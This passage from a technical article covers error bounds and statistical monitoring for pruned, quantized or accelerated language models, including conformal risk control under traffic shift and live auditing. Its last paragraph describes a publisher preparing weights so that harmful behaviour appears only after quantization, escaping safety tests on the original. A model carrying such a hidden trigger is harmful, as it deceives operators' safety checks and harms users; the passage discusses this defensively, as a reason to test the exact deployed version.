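where a is a setting between 0 and 1. In the example, a = 0.2 raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.375. With a = 0.5, the system accepts every proposal and its output is simply the draft model's. The rule can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/(1 − a), or 1.25 for a = 0.2. Over ten tokens, however, that factor can compound to 9.3, and over 100 tokens the limit is useless. An operator who uses a relaxed variant is therefore back to testing it on a calibration set.

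Even the exact rule holds only in exact arithmetic. Felicio found that in a common 16-bit format, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16% of steps. At that rate, a 500-token answer contains about six ties. Checking several tokens at once can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, so the accelerated system may pick a different token at a tie or near-tie. The original model has the same run-to-run variation, which does not obviously favour wrong answers.

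### Bounds from the size of the weights

For large networks, a cheaper alternative to verification is a formula that limits the output error in terms of the weights. Let ‖W‖ be the most that a layer's weights W can stretch a vector. If pruning or rounding changes W to W′, the layer's output on an input x changes by at most ‖W − W′‖·‖x‖. Each later layer can magnify this error by at most its own ‖W‖. For a network with simple layers and no constant terms, adding up the contributions gives

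‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · Σₖ ‖Wₖ − W′ₖ‖ · (product of the norms of all the other layers),

where the product uses W′ for the layers before k and W for those after it.

This bound is uniform, meaning it holds for every input up to a given size. But it is usually far too loose, because it assumes that each layer magnifies the error as much as it can. In a network of 30 layers that can each double the size of a vector, a change of size 0.001 in one layer gives a bound of more than 500,000 for an input of size 1.

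Sharper formulas tend to give up uniformity:

| Approach | What it limits | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | Difference between outputs | Every input up to a given size |
| Differential verification | Difference between outputs | Every input in a chosen region |
| Guo | Mean squared output error over random rounding | The calibration inputs |
| Chee and colleagues | Expected squared error | Future inputs, on average |

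Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, studied quantizers that process a network layer by layer and adjust each layer to compensate for errors in the earlier ones. Guo used a two-weight network to refute a published guarantee that this compensation never makes the output worse. If the inherited error is −0.10 and the new rounding error is +0.11, the total error is only 0.01, and removing the inherited error raises it to 0.11. Compensation does help on average in networks without nonlinear steps if the rounding errors average zero whatever came before and their variance does not depend on the adjustment. Even under these conditions, it can still do harm in networks with nonlinear steps.

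Guo's results hold for a fixed set of calibration inputs. In experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models rounded to 4 bits, half-strength compensation beat plain rounding in every test. However, choosing the strength to reduce loss on one text did not reliably reduce loss on new text.

The result for pruning is an average over future inputs. Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, remove neurons whose outputs the remaining neurons can reproduce, and adjust the next layer to compensate. For a network with one hidden layer, they bound the pruned network's expected squared error by

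(√R₀ + √D)²,

where R₀ is the original's expected squared error and D is the expected squared difference between the two networks. If R₀ is 0.04 and D is 0.01, the pruned network's error is at most 0.09. A rare group of inputs could still have a very large error.

For a network with 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the bound on D also becomes useful only when the sample is much larger than ten million, assuming an unspecified constant in the theorem is 1. Chee and colleagues think this part of their analysis is loose. An operator who only wants to bound an average would do better to test the finished network on a few hundred held-out inputs.

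Their pruning method seems to preserve the original model's answers well. They halved the computation of an image classifier with 93.6% accuracy, using several methods that all kept accuracy between 93.2% and 93.6%. The network pruned by their method gave the same answer as the original on 97.3% of test images. A network pruned by removing small weights and then retrained agreed with the original on only 93.2%, about the same as a network trained separately from scratch (93.0%). These sample averages don't guarantee the answer on any one image, but they suggest that an operator who wants few changed answers should be wary of heavy retraining after pruning.

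## How deployment can void a guarantee

A condition of a guarantee can hold at calibration and fail later, because the traffic changes or engineers repeatedly reuse the same data. The calibration inputs may also have been less independent than they looked. Even if every condition holds, the model may get worse in ways that the loss function does not measure.

### Moving a certified rule to new questions

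Dong and colleagues measured how a change in traffic affects early exit in reasoning models. They certified stopping rules on one benchmark, with a limit of 5% on lost answers, then applied them to another benchmark with the same model. Across four models, this gave 44 ordered pairs of benchmarks. The fixed token budget and the learned rule each exceeded the limit in 18 pairs. In their worst pairs, the fixed budget lost 50.8% of the answers and the learned rule lost 45.0%.

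Most failures came from moving to questions that need longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B reasons for an average of 1,459 tokens on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and 4,309 on MATH-500, so a budget that suits GSM8K cuts off much of the work on MATH-500. After this move, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of the answers and the learned rule 21.6%. In the 22 pairs where the new benchmark needed longer reasoning, the fixed budget broke the limit 17 times and the learned rule 16 times. In the opposite direction, the fixed budget broke it once and the learned rule twice, but both were far too cautious and gave up much of the possible saving. The learned rule showed no sign of adapting better than the fixed budget, even though it examines each question before it stops.

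Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs, even when the learned rule kept its old classifier. Recalibration takes at least 59 labelled questions from the new workload, or 72 if the operator wants to choose between the two kinds of rule. With 25 or 50 questions, no rule passed and the system went back to full reasoning. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a switch between benchmarks is a larger change than most services see, so 18 in 44 is not an estimate of how often a live service would fail.

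### Bounding the damage from a shift

If an operator knows how far the traffic has moved, a simple bound limits the harm. The total variation between old and new traffic is the largest change in the share of any set of inputs. The inputs on which a fixed setting loses the answer are one such set, so their share can rise by at most that amount. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the general version. For losses between 0 and B,

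R_new(λ̂) ≤ R_old(λ̂) + B·TV(old, new).

Suppose a tenth of the new traffic consists of a kind of question absent from the old traffic, and the rest is unchanged. The total variation distance between the old and new traffic is 0.1, so a 5% risk could rise to as much as 15%. The risk nearly reaches that bound if the compressed or accelerated model fails on every new question, because it is then 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

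In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a related bound for independent inputs that may each come from a different source:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + B·Σᵢ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁),

where Zᵢ is the i-th calibration input with its right answer and Zₙ₊₁ is the future one. Because the formula adds up the distances, it becomes useless for large calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs that are all 0.1 away from the new traffic, the extra term is 100, although no loss rate can exceed 1.

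Farinhas and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, which suits traffic that drifts slowly. The operator gives each calibration input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent inputs, and picks the least cautious setting for which

(Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B)/(Σᵢ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss can then exceed α by at most the loss range times a weighted average of distances, so old inputs that no longer resemble the traffic have little effect. The operator must choose the weights without looking at the data, and each input's loss must be monotone in the setting. The distances are usually unknown, so the operator can apply the method without knowing how large the excess might be.

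Discounting old data also shrinks the sample. If weights fall by 1% with each older input, they add up to about 99 however long the history is, and the reserve for the unseen future loss is always one percentage point. If they fall by 10%, they add up to about 9 and the reserve is 10 points, so no setting can meet a 5% limit, even if no past input showed any loss. Meeting a 5% limit requires weights that fall by at most 5% per input.

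### Reweighting for a known change in the mix

An operator who knows which inputs have become more common can do better. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old. For a new input x, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the least cautious setting with

(Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)B)/(Σᵢ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

For monotone losses, this restores the guarantee in expectation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration questions are in Finnish, and a setting loses 12 of those and 18 of the other 900. The measured loss is 3%. If the Finnish share then triples to 30%, each Finnish question gets a weight of 3 and each other question a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The weighted loss is

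(3 × 12 + 0.78 × 18)/(3 × 100 + 0.78 × 900) = 5%,

and the allowance for the future input pushes it just over a 5% limit. The operator needs a more cautious setting.

The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so the right answer to a given input must stay the same. An operator who counts changed answers does not need this condition, because the loss on a given input then depends only on the two models. Getting the ratio w(x) right is harder. In the example it depends on language alone, which is correct only if Finnish speakers still ask the same things as before. An operator can estimate the ratio from unlabelled new traffic by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the effect of estimated weights to future work. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of input that are missing from the calibration set.

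Guarantees for separate groups that together cover everyone still hold when the mix of groups changes, so the data don't have to be reweighted to match the new mix. However, the inputs within each group must still resemble those used to establish the guarantees.

Some systems instead adjust the setting continuously. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, point out that early-exit thresholds chosen on a fixed validation set can fail when the inputs shift. Their system tries different thresholds on live traffic and learns which best balances reliability against computation. Because live traffic has no labels, the system multiplies the model's confidence by a reliability score from a second network, then subtracts a penalty for each layer used. They report speedups of 1.7 to 2.1 times with a performance drop below 2%. However, the second network learned its scores from earlier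 labelled data, and nothing checks them after release. A shift that makes the model wrongly confident could also make the reliability score wrong, so this approach does not replace a calibration set from the new traffic.

### Many questions, few independent units

The binomial test assumes that inputs are independent. Suppose a compressed or accelerated model fails completely for 6% of users, perhaps because of how they format their documents, and works perfectly for the rest. An operator collects 50 questions from each of 20 users. There is a 29% chance that none of the 20 is an affected user. In that case, the operator would see no failures in 1,000 questions and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk is at most 0.3%, when it is actually 6%.

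The remedy is to count users instead of questions. With no losses among 20 users, the upper limit is 13.9%, which is valid but too high to be useful. Collecting one question from each of 1,000 people would lower it, but collecting more questions from the same 20 would not.

For the same reason, the 9,000 POPE questions that Tan and colleagues used count as only 500 units, one per photograph. With the limit on changed answers set at 2%, an average of at most 1.7% of answers changed on the test photographs.

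How much information the extra questions add depends on the correlation ρ between the losses within a unit. For N questions in units of m, the average is about as precise as it would be with

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For 9,000 questions in units of 18, that is 9,000 if ρ is 0, about 2,050 if ρ is 0.2, and 500 if ρ is 1. This formula is useful for planning, but it describes only the variance and gives no finite-sample guarantee. For that, the operator should average the losses within each unit and apply a bound for graded losses, such as the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, to the unit averages.

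Averaging by unit also changes what the guarantee limits. If one user asks 1,000 questions and another asks two, both users' averages count equally, so the average loss per user can be low even when a large share of all answers is lost. An operator who wants to limit the share of all answers lost can instead sample individual requests at random from a large volume of traffic, where two sampled requests will rarely come from the same user.

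### Calibration data that engineers keep using

A calibration set stops being held out once its results influence the design. Suppose that on 1,000 calibration questions, pruning turns 60 of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. An engineer studies those 60 questions and adjusts the pruning until the model gets 40 of them right. The measured loss is now 2%, but the loss on new questions may still be close to 6%, because the adjustments may have helped only with the questions the engineer studied.

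Researchers can avoid this by fixing the candidates first. Dong and colleagues used a separate pool of questions to choose and order their thresholds before they saw any calibration answers. Tan and colleagues fixed the design of their two-attempt system before looking at the calibration data.

A product team that releases a new version every month cannot settle everything in advance, but it can collect a fresh calibration set for each release and divide the permitted chance of a false guarantee among the releases. For ten releases, with a 5% limit on lost answers and 95% confidence overall, each release needs at least 104 inputs with no lost answers, or 1,040 in total.

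The team can also reuse one set safely if someone outside the team holds the data, runs the test and reports only whether each version passed. The team's second version can then depend on the calibration data in only two ways, its third in four, and so on. Over ten rounds, the team could submit any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 versions, and that list doesn't depend on the data. Bonferroni's correction for 1,023 versions therefore covers whichever ones the team submits. This takes at least 194 inputs with no lost answers, fewer than a fifth of what ten fresh sets would need. The argument fails if the team sees the score or the lost questions.

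### Serving a different system from the one tested

The setting is certified only for a particular combination of model, software and hardware. As earlier examples showed, a different processor or a faulty 8-bit implementation can change a model's answers even when its weights are sound. The operator should therefore run the calibration inputs through the same software that will serve users.

Ordinary randomness in a model's output does not void the guarantee. When Dong and colleagues ran their learned rule in a live serving engine, the model wrote new reasoning for each request, so the rule stopped at the predicted point in only 53% to 58% of requests. The share of questions that stopped early was still within five percentage points of the prediction. Their guarantee covers this variation because the calibration reasoning was also sampled randomly, but it does not cover a new prompt template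 or a different sampling temperature.

Software updates are easy to check without labels. The operator saves the compressed or accelerated model's answers to a few thousand inputs, runs the same inputs after each update and counts how many answers changed. Two runs with no update in between show how many changes to expect by chance.

### Auditing a live service

Other changes are visible only in live traffic, and the served answers alone do not reveal them. Dong and colleagues explain that recognising a lost answer requires the original model's answer, which the compressed or accelerated version is meant to avoid computing. A lost answer also looks like any other to the user. The operator therefore has to run the original on a random sample of requests and compare the two models' answers. Complaints are a poor substitute because users report only the errors they notice.

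Suppose the limit is 1% and the operator wants 95% confidence. The binomial test gives the number of audits needed:

| Lost answers found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits needed to show a loss below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | 913 | 1,049 |

A version with a true loss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without a lost answer. For a 90% chance of passing, the operator needs about 2,550 audits, with up to 17 lost answers allowed.

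An audit of 2,550 requests covers a small share of most services' traffic, and few of those requests need human review. When the two models give the same answer, there is no accuracy loss on that request, so people need to judge only the requests where the answers differ. If 3% of answers change, that leaves about 77 to check. With free text, someone also has to decide which answers count as different.

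### Looking every week without raising false alarms

A test designed to be used once gives too many false alarms if the operator repeats it. Suppose a service's loss is exactly at its limit, and the operator tests it each week on new audits with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an operator who recalculates an ordinary confidence bound as data arrives. The bound had the right error rate when checked once, but its false-alarm rate soon passed the permitted 10% when checked continuously.

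Their alternative starts with an upper limit U on the risk before release. After each audit, it computes a lower limit Lₜ on the average risk since release, using a method that keeps all these lower limits valid at once. The alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If U is wrong with probability at most δ₁ and any of the lower limits is wrong with probability at most δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The method needs independent audits and a bounded loss, but the traffic may keep drifting and the right answers may arrive late. An operator can also compare Lₜ with a fixed limit.

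This alarm tracks the loss, so harmless changes do not set it off. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Of the distortions they tried, only one, shifting the digits, consistently raised the error rate by more than was permitted, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. An alarm that responded to any unusual input would have gone off for the harmless distortions too.

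*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a betting game, like the one behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound. A simple version for a 1% limit works as follows. A gambler starts with one coin. Each lost answer doubles the money, and every other audit multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true risk is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because

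0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1.

If the risk is any lower, the gambler loses money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore check the gambler's total after every audit and raise the alarm at 20 coins, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

Five lost answers in the first 51 audits would set off this alarm. If the risk is 5% from the start, the alarm takes about 130 audits on average, and if it is 2%, a little over 800. The stakes in this version suit a risk of about 2%. With a risk between 1% and 1.4%, the gambler tends to lose money and may never reach 20 coins. Better versions adjust the stake as the audits come in, but small increases still take longer to detect under any method. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is shorter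 for larger increases.

A long period of low risk also delays the alarm. After 1,000 audits at a risk of 0.5%, the gambler typically has about a thousandth of a coin left. If the risk then jumps to 2%, the gambler needs about 1,700 more audits just to get back to one coin. Methods that track the average risk since release have a similar weakness, because old successes offset new failures.

As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every audit and raising the alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ audits on average. For an average of at least 10,000 audits, each gambler would need to reach 10,000 coins, and the alarm would come, on average, at most about 2,400 audits after the risk rose to 2%.

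Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to speed up detection when right answers are scarce. Another model supplies labels for a large number of inputs, and people label a few. The estimated risk is

(average loss by machine labels on the large set) + (average of true loss minus loss by machine label on the small set).

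The second term corrects for the machine's mistakes on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the machine labels are poor. Good machine labels make the estimate less noisy.

In one test, an alarm monitored the risk of a small language model that answered questions, using one human label and 15 machine labels per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, and an adjustable weight on the machine labels, it came at about step 450. That was still about 170 steps late, even though the experiment allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which most operators would find too high.

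This method monitors a model's error rate, but an operator could adapt it to monitor lost answers by using changed answers as the machine-labelled loss. The operator would then run the original model on the large set to find the changed answers, and people would judge a small random sample of them.

After an alarm, the safest response is to serve the original model while collecting a new calibration set. The new set should contain only requests from after the change, because older requests would make the increase in losses look smaller.

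### Harms outside the loss function

A guarantee limits only the errors that the loss function measures. In Tan and colleagues' tests, attention-based token dropping made LLaVA-1.5-7B leave many objects out of its descriptions of photographs. However, about 24% of the objects it mentioned were not in the photograph, compared with 25% for the original model, so an operator who limited only invented objects would have approved the change.

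The reliability of confidence scores is another example. Many systems apply a temperature correction fitted to the original model, and engineers may keep using it after they add token dropping. On POPE, this left FastV with an average mismatch of 0.178 between confidence and accuracy, more than four times the mismatch with a correction fitted to the pruned model. For two better selection rules, the old correction raised the mismatch from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Anyone who sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have to refit the correction, even if a guarantee on lost answers still holds.

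Refusals and safety behaviour need their own losses, because a quantized model could keep its score in mathematics while answering harmful requests that the original refused, or refusing harmless ones that the original answered. An operator can count each of these errors as a separate loss with its own limit. For guarantees in expectation, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the operator can calibrate the setting separately for each loss and use the most cautious value, provided every loss is monotone in that setting. Refusals may well not be monotone in a pruning ratio or an exit threshold, in which case the operator can use Learn then Test with the largest p-value across the losses.

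The test inputs must also suit the harm being measured. Ordinary traffic contains few harmful requests, so a limit on the average loss over all requests would permit a large loss on the harmful ones. The operator needs a separate sample of at least 299 harmful requests to show with 95% confidence that the compressed or accelerated model newly complies with fewer than 1% of such requests. The 1% limit holds only for requests that resemble the sample. Attackers choose their prompts and reuse those that work, so exchangeability is a poor assumption here.

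A model's publisher can also prepare it so that harmful behaviour appears only after a user quantizes it. Safety tests on the original would miss this behaviour, and testing the quantized model on ordinary questions might miss it too. An operator who downloads weights from an unfamiliar publisher should run the safety tests on the exact quantized version that users will get. Even then, a random sample will probably miss the behaviour if it appears only on rare inputs that the publisher chose.
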